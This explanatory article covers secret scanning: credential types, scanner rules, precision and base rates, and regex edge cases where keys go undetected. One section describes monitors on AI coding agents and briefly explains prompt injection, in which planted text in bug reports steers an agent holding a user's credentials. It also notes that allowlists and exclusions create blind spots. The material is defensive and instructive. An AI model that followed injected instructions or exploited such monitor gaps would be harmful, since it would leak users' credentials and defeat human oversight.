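# False Positives in Secret Detection and What They Cost the Oversight of AI Agents

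## Secrets, scanners and monitors on AI agents

Secret detection is the automated search of text, such as source code, log files or chat messages, for passwords, access keys and other credentials left where others can read them. Software companies first used it to catch their own programmers' mistakes. More recently they have also used it to check what AI agents read, write and run. In both uses some of the alerts are wrong, and people have to deal with those as well as the correct ones.

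### What a secret is

A secret, or credential, is a string that grants access to a system. Programs need them as much as people do. An online shop's server has to prove to a payment company that it belongs to the shop, and it usually does this by sending a long string that the payment company issued. Here are three common kinds, all invented:

```
API key            acme_live_7Qm2xT9vLk4RzB8nWc3Yd6

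Connection string  postgresql://billing:otter-Tram-62@db.example.com/invoices

Private key        -----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----
                   q7Zt0LmXc4Vb9RkPe2... (two dozen more lines)
                   -----END PRIVATE KEY-----
```

An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls through which programs use each other, and an API key identifies one program to another company's service. The connection string tells a program where to find a database and how to log in. Its password is `otter-Tram-62`, between the colon and the @ sign. A private key is the half of a cryptographic key pair that its owner must never share, and a server or a developer uses it to prove identity.

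The API key starts with a fixed prefix, so anyone who knows the issuer's format can recognise it, but the database password could be any string. GitGuardian, a security company that sells secret scanning, calls the first kind of secret "specific" and the second "generic" in its yearly count of leaks, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), and notes that generic secrets have historically produced more false positives.

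### Why a leaked secret is dangerous

Most of these strings work for anyone who has them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that whoever holds such a credential can use it from any machine, for anything it permits. With a secret key for the payment company Stripe, for example, a stranger can list a shop's customers, create charges and issue refunds, according to SC Media's *Over 50,000 Stripe API keys exposed, highlighting fraud risks* (2026). The researchers behind that finding tried a sample of working keys and, within 17 hours, had reached customer lists and set up fraudulent payment links. In Uber's 2016 data breach, attackers used a key to the company's Amazon cloud account that they had found in its code, according to *Keys on Doormats* (2026).

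Strangers can find a publicly posted key within minutes. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, posted Amazon keys to the code-hosting site GitHub as bait. Within minutes, emails arrived reporting that someone had tried them. Almost all of the attempts came from a single company, not from many thieves, but a thief could have been just as fast.

The most commonly cited figure for the scale of the problem comes from GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% on the year before. A scanner produced this count, so the count is only as accurate as the scanner. GitGuardian used a machine-learning filter to remove likely false positives and reran the improved process on its data back to 2021, so that the growth would not merely reflect a change of method. For error-prone detectors, it counted a string only if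 its first occurrence passed an extra check. The count excludes private code, where GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

Counting only credentials that still work gives a much smaller figure. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of 224 million public repositories, in which the company tried each candidate credential on the service that had issued it. In July 2026, 543,699 of them still worked, and half of those had been public for more than two years. This figure is not directly comparable with GitGuardian's, which covers a year's new leaks whether or not they still worked. Truffle Security scanned a snapshot from August 2025 that did not include earlier versions of the files.

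### What a secret scanner does

A secret scanner is a program that searches text for secrets and raises an alert for each one it accepts. Suppose it opens a settings file with these three lines:

```
payment_key = "acme_live_7Qm2xT9vLk4RzB8nWc3Yd6"
db_password = "changeme"
build_id    = "9f2c41d07be85a36c1f0e7d2b94a6835"
```

The scanner first picks out candidates, meaning strings that might be secrets. It could pick all three here: the top one for its prefix, the middle one because it is next to the word "password", and the last because it looks random. Then it filters them. A sensible filter drops `changeme`, a placeholder that programmers type until they fill in the real value. It should also drop the build number, which only labels one version of the program and grants no access. But the build number looks at least as random as a real key, so a filter that relies on appearance will let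 it through.

The scanner raises an alert for every candidate that survives, typically with the file, the line and the suspected type of secret. A person then has to decide whether the alert is right and, if it is, revoke the credential at the service that issued it and replace it, which security teams call rotation. Deleting the line from the file does not help, because anyone who copied the key still has it. GitHub's *Secret scanning*, a documentation page, advises owners to rotate immediately and adds that, once they have, removing the old copy from the record is slow and often unnecessary. GitHub also passes some credentials directly to the companies that issued them, which can revoke them without waiting for the owner.

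Rotating a leaked key can be hard work. The same key may sit in several repositories, in build systems and in packaged copies of the program, and anything that still depends on it stops working when the owner revokes it. GitGuardian thinks many teams leave leaked keys alone for this reason. In January 2026, it retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Even correct alerts often lead to no action, so false positives don't explain every ignored alert.

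### Where a scanner runs

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that records every version of every file in a project. The files and their history make up a "repository". A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit" on their own machine and later "pushes" it to a shared server such as GitHub.

A scanner can run before the commit, while the secret is still on one person's computer and easy to remove. It can also run at the push. GitHub's push protection, described in *What is push protection?*, blocks a push that contains a secret it recognises and explains why. A scanner can also search a repository's whole history, including versions that nobody has opened for years. GitHub's scanner covers all branches (parallel lines of work in the same project) and the comments and discussions around the code, and it rescans periodically when GitHub adds new types of secret.

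A false alert at a commit or push interrupts someone's work, and they will want it gone. In a scan of old code, it adds an entry to a list that may go unread. Truffle Security estimates that push protection, which blocks pushes containing credentials it recognises, roughly halved the rate at which those credentials reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials Truffle Security found were of kinds that push protection does not recognise.

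### Coding agents and their monitors

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by acting on a computer. The programmer gives it a goal, such as "fix the failing tests", and it runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the relevant files and runs the tests again, often taking dozens of steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one widely used agent, states that the agent can run any command the user could run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

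An AI agent can usually log in wherever its user can. Ganesan points out that agents inherit the credentials on the developer's machine, such as GitHub tokens and cloud accounts. Agents also read text written by strangers, in bug reports for example, and that text can contain instructions that the agent then follows. This attack, called prompt injection, lets an outsider steer a program that has someone else's credentials.

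People watch some coding agents much more closely than others. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels, 0 to 5, by what the tool may do without permission. At level 3, the agent runs commands and a person approves each command or only the risky ones. At level 4, the person sees only the finished work. The same product can run at either level, depending on its settings.

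An agent monitor is any check on an agent's inputs, outputs or actions that can warn, redact, block or ask a person. The checker may be a person, another AI model or a few lines of code. In a simple example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Claude Code passes a command to a small script just before the agent runs it. The script looks for `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole folder without asking for confirmation. If the script finds it, it returns "deny", the command does not run, and the agent receives the reason. A script that runs before a command can also let the command through, change it, or show the user an approval prompt to allow or refuse that one action. A script that runs after the command can replace the output before the AI model sees it, but cannot undo what the command did.

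Secret scanners can also monitor AI agents. GitGuardian's command-line scanner, ggshield, plugs into Claude Code and several other agents. According to GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks*, it scans the user's prompt, each command or file the agent is about to use, and the resulting output. If it finds a secret in the prompt or in what the agent is about to use, it normally blocks the step. If the secret appears only in the output, ggshield can withhold that output from the model in some agents, but in others it can only notify the user, who should then rotate the credential. An agent might open a file of passwords while fixing a fault and send the contents to the company that runs the AI model. A scanner that runs only on commits or pushes would miss this leak because it involves neither.

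Similarly, when an agent works through GitHub's connection for AI tools, GitHub blocks secrets in the agent's responses and in actions such as opening an issue. The user can remove the secret or, if the settings allow, override the block.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose that a scanner examines 1,000 strings, of which 50 are real secrets, with this (invented) result:

| | Alert | No alert |
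|---|---|---|
| Real secret | 40 true positives | 10 misses |
| Not a secret | 20 false positives | 930 correctly passed over |

A true positive is an alert on a real secret. A false positive is an alert on something else, like the build number above. A miss is a real secret that raised no alert. Two ratios sum up most of what a user wants to know:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 40 out of 60, or 67%.
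- Recall is the share of real secrets that trigger an alert. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

Precision also depends on how rare real secrets are in the text, so the same scanner can have high precision on one collection of files and low precision on another.

A scanner can have high precision but low recall. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of web applications, tested nine scanners against 194 known credentials and checked the other strings by hand. The scanner Titus reached 78.4% precision but only 20.6% recall, so most of its alerts were right, but it missed about four secrets in five. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false positives, so even if it had found all 194 credentials, its precision could not have passed about 12%.

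High precision alone can mean very little. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared tools that check automated build scripts. In its test for exposed secrets, ggshield scored 100% for precision but found only one of the four cases. The sample is far too small to rank a scanner on, and the test also covered careless handling of secrets, which ggshield is not designed to find.

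### The question for oversight

An alert protects nothing unless someone acts on it. The SANS contributor who planted the Amazon keys was soon overwhelmed by alert emails and turned them off, even though the alerts were correct. People seem likely to lose patience faster with wrong alerts, but one anecdote is not enough to show that.

Warnings are also easy to switch off. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* gives a single command that adds the last detected string to an ignore list, so later scans skip it. This is the right remedy for a false positive, but a person in a hurry who has stopped looking closely can use the same command on a real secret.

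The technical question is which detection methods give alerts that are usually right, and how many real secrets they miss in exchange. The human question is whether people overseeing AI agents keep checking alerts that are often wrong, or start to dismiss them without checking and turn the monitors off.

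## What counts as a false positive, and why rare events make most alerts wrong

Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what the detector is meant to report. People have used at least five tests for secret scanners. The loosest accepts any string that looks like a credential. Others require that a service issued the credential, that it still works, or that it gives a stranger access that could do harm. The strictest accepts an alert only if someone has to act on it now.

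### Five hard cases

Scanners often report strings that pass some of these tests and fail others:

| | Looks like a credential | Was issued as one | Still works | Gives harmful access | Needs action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in documentation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Test-mode key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Revoked token | Yes | Yes | No | No | Perhaps an investigation |
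| Key that is public by design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if set up as intended | Only if it opens too much |
| Live key copied into 50 commits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once, not 50 times |

In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) checked all ten alerts that one scanner raised on four open-source projects. Six were on a documentation placeholder, a template for a database address with "username" and "password" in place of real values. The scanner rated these six alerts critical, its highest severity.

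Test-mode keys are real credentials, but they give access only to a practice version of a service. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule for Stripe keys that accepts four prefixes: `sk_live_`, `sk_test_`, `pk_live_` and `pk_test_`. Stripe uses `sk` for secret keys and `pk` for publishable ones, which belong in web pages. A thief could do real damage only with an `sk_live_` key, but the rule reports all four kinds, as well as the dummy value `sk_live_11111111111111`. GitGuardian calls test and dummy credentials "negotiable" and accepts that its own filter will drop some of them.

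Whether an alert on a revoked key is a false positive depends on whether a correct alert has to find a working key or only a key that some service issued. *Keys on Doormats* searched about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services and found roughly 2 million candidates. The services confirmed that 1,748 of them, or 0.09%, still worked. The rejected candidates for Stripe were well-formed keys that someone had revoked or replaced, so they are false positives only if the key has to work. The candidates for GitHub, 1.9 million of the total, were mostly tracking numbers and file fingerprints, which are false positives under either definition. They matched because the search pattern accepted any run of 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).

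An alert about a leaked key can be useful even if the key is no longer valid. GitGuardian and Google matched 4.5% of 1 million leaked private keys to certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Only 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025, but half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked. Someone could have misused those keys while their certificates were valid, so the owners might well want to investigate.

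An alert on a published key can go from false to correct without any change to the key. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets, and website owners put them in their pages, where any visitor can read them. An alert on such a key was a false positive until Google's AI service, Gemini, began to accept the same keys. The software developer Willison (2026) explains that if someone enables Gemini after a developer has published a harmless map key, anyone with the old key can use it to open private files and run up charges. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, reports nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites, and an alert on any of them would now be correct.

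Owners don't always know what their keys allow, either. *Keys on Doormats* reports that when the researchers contacted the affected websites, some owners replied that the exposed keys were safe because they were public or read-only. Several of these owners didn't know that their keys allowed more than that. Another had published a working Amazon key on purpose. It could only add data to one stream, and the company had accepted the risk of junk data and extra costs.

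Precision also depends on whether you count alerts or distinct strings. Suppose a scanner raises 50 alerts on one live key, copied into 50 commits, and 50 more on 50 different harmless strings. Precision is 50% if you count alerts, but about 2% if you count distinct strings, because only one of the 51 is a secret. Rotating the key once deals with all 50 correct alerts.

Secrets are often copied many times. GitGuardian examined the data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 computers and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Recall also depends on how secrets are counted. Basak and colleagues tested scanners on SecretBench, a public collection of hand-labelled candidates. Its 15,084 true entries contain only 4,457 distinct secrets. The 2023 version of GitHub's scanner found 3% of the true entries at the right commit, file and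 line, but 36% of the distinct secrets somewhere in the right repository.

### Secrets in agent tool configurations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data. Developers list the tools in a configuration file, and popular setup guides show them how to type an API key or database password directly into it. In public GitHub code from 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked.

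Both numbers come from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which GitGuardian published in March 2026. The 2,117 credentials were "verified as working at the time of detection", a condition that GitGuardian's blog summary leaves out. Some may have stopped working since.

The 8.8% figure counts only credentials confirmed to work, so it should not be treated as the scanner's precision. The other 21,891 alerts may include revoked keys and credentials that GitGuardian cannot test, and some were probably never credentials. GitGuardian does not say how many there are of each. It does report a precision of about 99% or more, from internal tests, for the filter that removes false positives among generic secrets. If that figure held for these files, about 99% of the alerts would be correct if any credential counts, but about 91% would be wrong if only confirmed working credentials count.

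GitGuardian itself has used both standards. In a blog post on how to compare scanners, it tests each finding and counts every invalid one as a false positive. In its 2026 report, it argues against setting priorities by validity alone, because its customers' open cases include 1.3 million secrets of kinds it cannot test. By its own scoring, 17,000 of these are critical and another 80,000 are high risk. GitGuardian sells a product that detects such secrets, but the general point seems right. A password for a database inside a private network may be dangerous even though no outside scanner can test it.

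A working key isn't always dangerous. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test environments. If that share held for agent tools, about 1,900 of the 2,117 working secrets would matter. Google API keys were the largest group, at 19.2% according to a GitGuardian web page. A successful login does not by itself show whether such a key gives access only to maps or also to someone's Gemini files.

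### From the false positive rate to precision

Even when people agree on what counts as a real secret, they can describe the same errors with two very different numbers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that wrongly trigger an alert, while precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If real secrets are rare enough, most of a scanner's alerts can be wrong even when its false positive rate is only 0.1%.

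Suppose a scanner examines 1,000,000 strings, of which 100 are real secrets, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 90%, it finds 90 of the secrets. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 wrong alerts on the 999,900 harmless strings. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts are correct, so precision is about 8%.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Out of N strings, N × base rate are real secrets, and the scanner finds the fraction given by its recall:

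```
correct alerts = N × base rate × recall
wrong alerts   = N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate
```

Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision. N appears in every term and cancels out:

```
                           recall × base rate
precision = ---------------------------------------------------------------
            recall × base rate  +  false positive rate × (1 − base rate)
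```

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for working out how likely something is after seeing evidence for it. In the next table, recall stays at 90% and the number of strings stays at 1,000,000. The number of real secrets varies in the first four rows, and the false positive rate varies in the last three.

| Real secrets | False positive rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
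| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

When secrets become ten times rarer, the scanner needs a false positive rate ten times lower to keep the same precision. Better recall hardly helps. In the example with 100 real secrets and a 0.1% false positive rate, finding all 100 instead of 90 would raise precision only from 8% to 9%.

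A scanner's precision can therefore fall because the scanner has worked well. If a company removes 90% of the secrets in its code, going from 1,000 to 100 in the table, the same scanner's precision drops from 47% to 8%. A team that looked only at precision might conclude that the scanner had got worse.

Alerts for rare events can still be mostly right. In *Keys on Doormats*, working tokens for the messaging service Telegram were about as rare as working GitHub tokens, with 186 and 119 found across the same websites. But 85% of the Telegram candidates worked, compared with about 0.006% of the GitHub ones. (The paper's text gives 0.0001% for GitHub, which does not match the counts in its table.) A Telegram token consists of a number, a colon and a long key, and few other strings on the web have that form. The GitHub pattern matched ordinary identifiers all over the web, so its false positive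 rate must have been far higher.

### Axelsson's argument

In computer security, the best-known version of this reasoning concerns intrusion detection, the automated search of logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it.

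*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000, journal version) introduces the fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

The main example is a small computer network with a few dozen users. It writes about 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves ten records, so about 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate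 rises to 1 in 1,000, even a detector that catches every intrusion raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are right.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of the detectors of the time. The best detectors came close to meeting it. Several others had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been correct.

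Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies in the example were assumptions. The expectation that a security officer would soon ignore such alarms was also an assumption. Axelsson based it on studies of people who run power stations and factories, knowing of no experiments on this in computer security. The arithmetic does not depend on either assumption, and it applies to any detector that searches for something rare.

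More than two decades later, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still call the base rate a main cause of alert fatigue. They cite a measurement from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. That figure is the precision of the original alerts, and it becomes the base rate for a second program that screens them before anyone sees them, so the second program has the same problem. If it caught 90% of the true alerts and wrongly passed on 0.1% of the rest, only about 8% of the alerts it passed on would concern a real attack.

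### What is a false positive rate a rate of?

Calculating precision requires only the alerts and a verdict on each. Calculating the false positive rate also requires a count of the harmless items the scanner did not flag, and source code has no natural unit for counting them. An item could be a string, a line, a file or a commit.

The scanner with 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones has a false positive rate of 0.1% when measured against all 999,900 harmless strings. If a first filter picked out 5,000 candidates, including the 90 secrets, and the scanner closely examined only those, its rate measured against the 4,910 harmless candidates would be about 20%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either rate, even though the alerts are the same and precision is 8% in both cases.

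Larger items are more likely to trigger a false alert. If each harmless string has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alert, a clean file with 100 strings has about a 10% chance of at least one false alert, and a clean file with 1,000 strings has a 63% chance.

The base rate also depends on the unit. GitGuardian found a secret in 5.6% of public repositories, but only about 1.5% of public commits in 2025 contained one. The share of single strings that are secrets must be far lower. The precision formula works with any of these units, as long as all the numbers in it use the same one.

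Axelsson also had to decide what to count as one event. The example treats ten log records as one event, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. If each record counted separately, the same rate would mean ten. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and left it to future work. Ndichu and colleagues instead count alerts that another system has already raised, so their false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly labels as malicious.

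Language models that look for secrets can also be scored on units smaller than a whole secret. In the model card for its Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) scores the detection of credentials in code both by tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and by exact spans, which count a secret as found only if the model marks its correct start and end. If a key has 20 tokens and the model marks 18 of them, its recall for that key is 90% by tokens and zero by exact spans.

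Recall also has to be estimated, because nobody knows how many secrets a large body of code contains. In the blog post on comparing scanners, GitGuardian suggests running several scanners on the same code and treating all the valid secrets found by any of them as the total. This measures every scanner against the same total, but it leaves out the secrets that all of them missed, so each scanner's recall looks higher than it is.

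### Findings per thousand lines

Some testers avoid the question of units by reporting alerts per thousand lines of code. Mishra ran three scanners over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects. GitHub Autopilot, which Mishra wrote, raised 0.034 alerts per thousand lines. Two widely used open-source scanners raised more, Gitleaks at 0.208 and TruffleHog at 0.233. Lines are easy to count, and the rate is easy to convert into a workload. At these rates, a program of a million lines would produce between 34 and 233 alerts.

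But findings per thousand lines counts correct alerts as well as wrong ones, and a scanner that reported nothing would score a perfect zero. Mishra describes a check of Autopilot's ten alerts, which were all wrong, but no check of the other two scanners' alerts.

The number of alerts also depends heavily on which code is scanned. One of the four projects was Autopilot itself, whose rules and tests are full of strings that look like credentials. Autopilot is set to skip these strings. The other scanners are not, and 49 of Gitleaks' 61 alerts and 41 of TruffleHog's 68 came from that project. Without it, the totals are 10 alerts for Autopilot, 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog, so Autopilot's large lead over Gitleaks almost disappears.

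Mishra also tested the scanners on 700 invented harmless examples, where the unit is clear and a false positive rate is easy to calculate. Autopilot raised 17 false alerts, a rate of 2.4%, and the other two raised none, even though Autopilot had the fewest alerts on real code. Mishra attributes this difference to the invented set having too many random-looking strings, which Autopilot handles badly, and too few of the documentation examples and settings that are common in real projects.

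## Regular expressions and entropy: finding strings that look like secrets

Most secret scanners start with regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The scanner picks out every piece of text that matches one. A regex can describe only the characters in and around a string, not who issued the string or what it gives access to, so it works well only if real credentials look different from other text.

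### A rule for one provider's keys

A provider-specific rule describes one issuer's format. GitLab's *Rule Development Process*, a guide from a company that hosts code, as GitHub does, gives this pattern for Stripe's live secret keys:

```
\bsk_live_[A-Za-z0-9]{99}\b
```

From left to right, it means:

```
\b             a word boundary
sk_live_       exactly these eight characters
[A-Za-z0-9]    one letter or digit
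{99}           ... repeated exactly 99 times
\b             another word boundary
```

A word boundary is a position with a letter, digit or underscore on one side and something else on the other, such as a space, a quotation mark or the end of the line. Without the boundary at the end, the rule would also match the first 107 characters of a longer string.

Ordinary text is very unlikely to contain such a string. The rule also does not match the dummy value `sk_live_11111111111111`, which the looser Stripe rule quoted earlier matches because it requires only 10 to 32 characters after the prefix. The archive of the Linux distribution Debian contains a copy of that looser rule in the file *gitleaks.toml*.

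The strict rule misses live keys of any other length, though. If Stripe changed the length of its keys, the rule would stop finding new ones and nobody would get a warning.

### A rule for any secret

Many credentials have no fixed format, so scanners also use generic rules, which usually look for a telltale word near a value. The test files of the scanner Gitleaks contain one, which is also in Debian's archive as Debian's *generic.toml*. Slightly simplified, it has these parts:

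```
(key|api|token|secret|client|passwd|password|auth|access)
                          any of these words, in upper or lower case
[0-9a-z\-_\t .]{0,20}     up to 20 more characters, such as the rest of a name
(=|:|>|...)               an equals sign, a colon or a similar symbol
[0-9a-z\-_.=]{10,150}     the value: 10 to 150 letters, digits or a few symbols
quote, space, backtick,
semicolon or end of line  what has to come straight after the value
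```

The scanner then drops any value whose entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are, is 3.5 or less.

In the settings file from the start of this subject, the rule flags the payment key because the name `payment_key` contains "key". It skips the placeholder password `changeme` because it has only eight characters, but it would also skip a real eight-character password. It skips the build number because the name `build_id` contains none of the listed words. If the programmer had called it `build_key`, the rule would have raised a false alert on the same string.

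Some generic rules are much cruder. Basak and colleagues inspected 50 false positives from each of the nine scanners in their 2023 study. The scanner Whispers used a pattern that ended in `[A-Za-z0-9_]+(key|token)$`, which matches one or more letters, digits or underscores followed by "key" or "token" at the end of the string. The placeholder "testkey" matches, and so does "sampletoken". A pattern for passwords, `(passwords?|passwd|pass|pwd)_?[0-9]*$`, makes both the underscore and the digits optional, so "pwd" alone is enough to match. `pwd` is also a common Unix command that prints the name of the current folder.

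The Whispers pattern was too loose, but it also missed real secrets. It required "key" or "token" at the end, so it did not match `api_key="xxxx"`, where "key" comes before the value.

### Keywords, allowlists and skipped files

Scanner developers can reduce these false positives by requiring more evidence around the string, listing harmless strings to ignore, or skipping whole files. Any of these methods can also make the scanner miss a real secret.

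A keyword proximity rule accepts a string only if a certain word is close to it. An API key for the monitoring service Datadog is 32 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, like the build number above, so GitLab's rule also requires a name such as `datadog_api_key` or `dd_api_key`, followed by a colon or equals sign, before the key. GitLab's software generates 14 spellings of the name to cover the naming conventions of different programming languages. Requiring the name removes the false alert on the build number, but GitLab warns that the rule also misses keys in comments and keys passed directly to a function. GitLab does not let such rules block a push, and its automated tests reject any that carry the tag for blocking.

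A looser rule only checks that a keyword appears near the string. In Basak and colleagues' study, TruffleHog looked for GitLab tokens by finding strings of 20 to 22 characters within 40 characters of the word "gitlab". A link to GitLab's documentation met both conditions, so TruffleHog reported `add-a-file-using-the-`, part of the page's address, as a token.

Keywords are still common in new scanners. *SecretSifter* (2026) describes a scanner for live web traffic with 134 rules for distinctive formats and another 52 that need a provider's name near the value. But websites usually send their code "minified", with variable names shortened to a letter or two. This breaks rules that depend on a variable's name, although the names of data fields, such as `clientSecret`, often survive. Rules that depend on the value's format still work, as *Secrets That Survive Everything* points out.

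An allowlist is a list of exceptions to a detection rule. *Express YourCELf*, a post by the creator of Gitleaks, includes part of the allowlist for the tool's generic rule. One entry drops any value made up only of letters, underscores, dots and hyphens. This removes ordinary names like `ThisIsAReallyLongString`, but also passphrases such as `otter-tram-lantern` and some random keys. If a service issues keys of 20 random letters and digits, about 3% of them contain no digit and would be dropped.

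Another entry exempts the words "rapid" and "capital", which trigger the rule because they contain "api". It could also exempt a real key stored under the name `rapid_api_key`. Other entries carry almost no risk. For example, Gitleaks ignores values that contain `000000`, a string that is common in placeholders and very rare in random keys.

Path exclusions make the scanner skip files by name or location. The configuration for pg_trickle, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database, excludes documentation, examples and tests, where made-up credentials are common. It also excludes everything in the `.github` folder, which holds the scripts that build and publish a project, and every file whose name starts with `docker-compose` and ends in `.yml`. Docker Compose files are used to start several programs together and often contain database passwords. If a developer pasted a live password into one of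 these Compose files or a file in `.github`, this scanner would not report it.

Gitleaks also has built-in exclusions for lists of installed packages and for copies of well-known JavaScript libraries. The change *feat: update global & generic allowlist* (October 2024) replaced a `+` with `*` in one of the library exclusions. With `+`, at least one character had to follow the library's name before `.js`, so the scanner still read `jquery.js`. With `*`, it skips that file. Both versions also skip `angular-settings.js`, which could easily be a company's own file with a key in it.

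A scanner that skips a file type can miss a lot of secrets. In 2023, ggshield skipped HTML files because they produced too many false positives. HTML files held 1,337 of the 15,084 real secrets in Basak and colleagues' test collection, or about 9%.

### Errors at the edge of a credential

People who write rules usually test them on a few sample credentials, most often between quotation marks. In a study from September 2026, Mishra tested what happens when the surroundings change. A program generated random credentials from each rule's own regex, so every credential fitted the rule by construction. The program then placed them in 12 settings:

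- between double quotes, between single quotes, or with no quotes
- in three kinds of configuration file
- as an argument to a function, in a list, in a web address, or next to extra spaces
- with an underscore or a hyphen as the last character

The study mainly tested Mishra's own scanner, GitHub Autopilot. Mishra tested 24 of its 43 rules with 120 credentials in each setting, leaving out rules that need a keyword nearby and rules for structures such as private key headers. For each credential, the program recorded whether the alert came from the right rule, another rule, or only a general entropy check, or whether there was no alert.

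An early version of the test stored each credential in a variable called `SECRET`. Generic rules matched that name, which made detection seem perfect and hid the failures of the specific rules. Mishra changed the name to `cfg_value` and ran the test again.

In the ten settings that changed only what surrounded the credential, the right rule raised the alert at least 99.76% of the time. Ending the credential in an underscore didn't reduce detection either. But when the credential ended in a hyphen, the right rule caught 52% of cases, the entropy check caught another 23%, and the remaining 25% raised no alert.

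Only five of the 24 rules allow a credential to end in a hyphen, so the 52% is an average over those five. The rules for Google Cloud keys and for keys to the email service SendGrid never worked in this setting. The other three worked 84% to 89% of the time. They cover OpenAI keys, Google login tokens and JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for proving that a user has logged in.

The cause is the word boundary. All five rules end in `\b`, but a hyphen is not a word character, and neither is a quotation mark. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, there is no boundary between them. The length part of the rule then decides what happens, as in this invented example:

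```
text     "Xk7Rm2Qw9t-"

rule A   \bX[A-Za-z0-9_-]{10}\b    exactly 10 characters after the X
rule B   \bX[A-Za-z0-9_-]{5,}\b    5 or more characters after the X
```

Rule A must match all ten characters, but there is no boundary after the hyphen, so it fails. Rule B can stop one character earlier because there is a boundary between the `t` and the hyphen. It reports `Xk7Rm2Qw9t`, the key without its last character. The alert correctly indicates that a key has leaked, but the reported string does not work as a key.

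When the regular expressions missed a credential, the entropy check could still catch it, but only if the string contained no dots. Autopilot therefore gave no alert for missed SendGrid keys, which contain dots. It still reported missed Google Cloud keys, which do not, but with medium severity instead of high.

This affects few real credentials. If the last character is equally likely to be any of the 64 permitted ones, 1 in 64 SendGrid keys ends in a hyphen and goes undetected. For Google login tokens, the rate is about 1 in 591.

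JWTs signed with HS256, a common method, cannot fail in this way. The signature is 256 bits long, and each character encodes six bits. The first 42 characters of the signature cover 252 bits, so the last character encodes only four and can take only 16 of the 64 possible values. The hyphen is not one of them. With the longer HS384 signature, the last character can take all 64 values, and about one token in 548 is missed.

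### Keys followed by a comma or bracket

Mishra ran the same test on Gitleaks 8.21.2 and found a different fault. Gitleaks recognised nine credential types in the test, but it always missed six of them when a closing bracket directly followed the key. The six included keys for Amazon, Stripe, SendGrid and Google Cloud. For example, Gitleaks found `cfg = "AKIA..."`, where `AKIA` is the start of an Amazon key, but missed `f(AKIA...)`.

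The rules for these six types end with a list of characters that may follow a key, much like the one at the end of the generic rule above. The list includes quotation marks, spaces, backticks and semicolons, but not commas, closing brackets of any kind, slashes, question marks or the `&` sign. The three unaffected types, two for GitHub and one for the messaging service Slack, have no such list.

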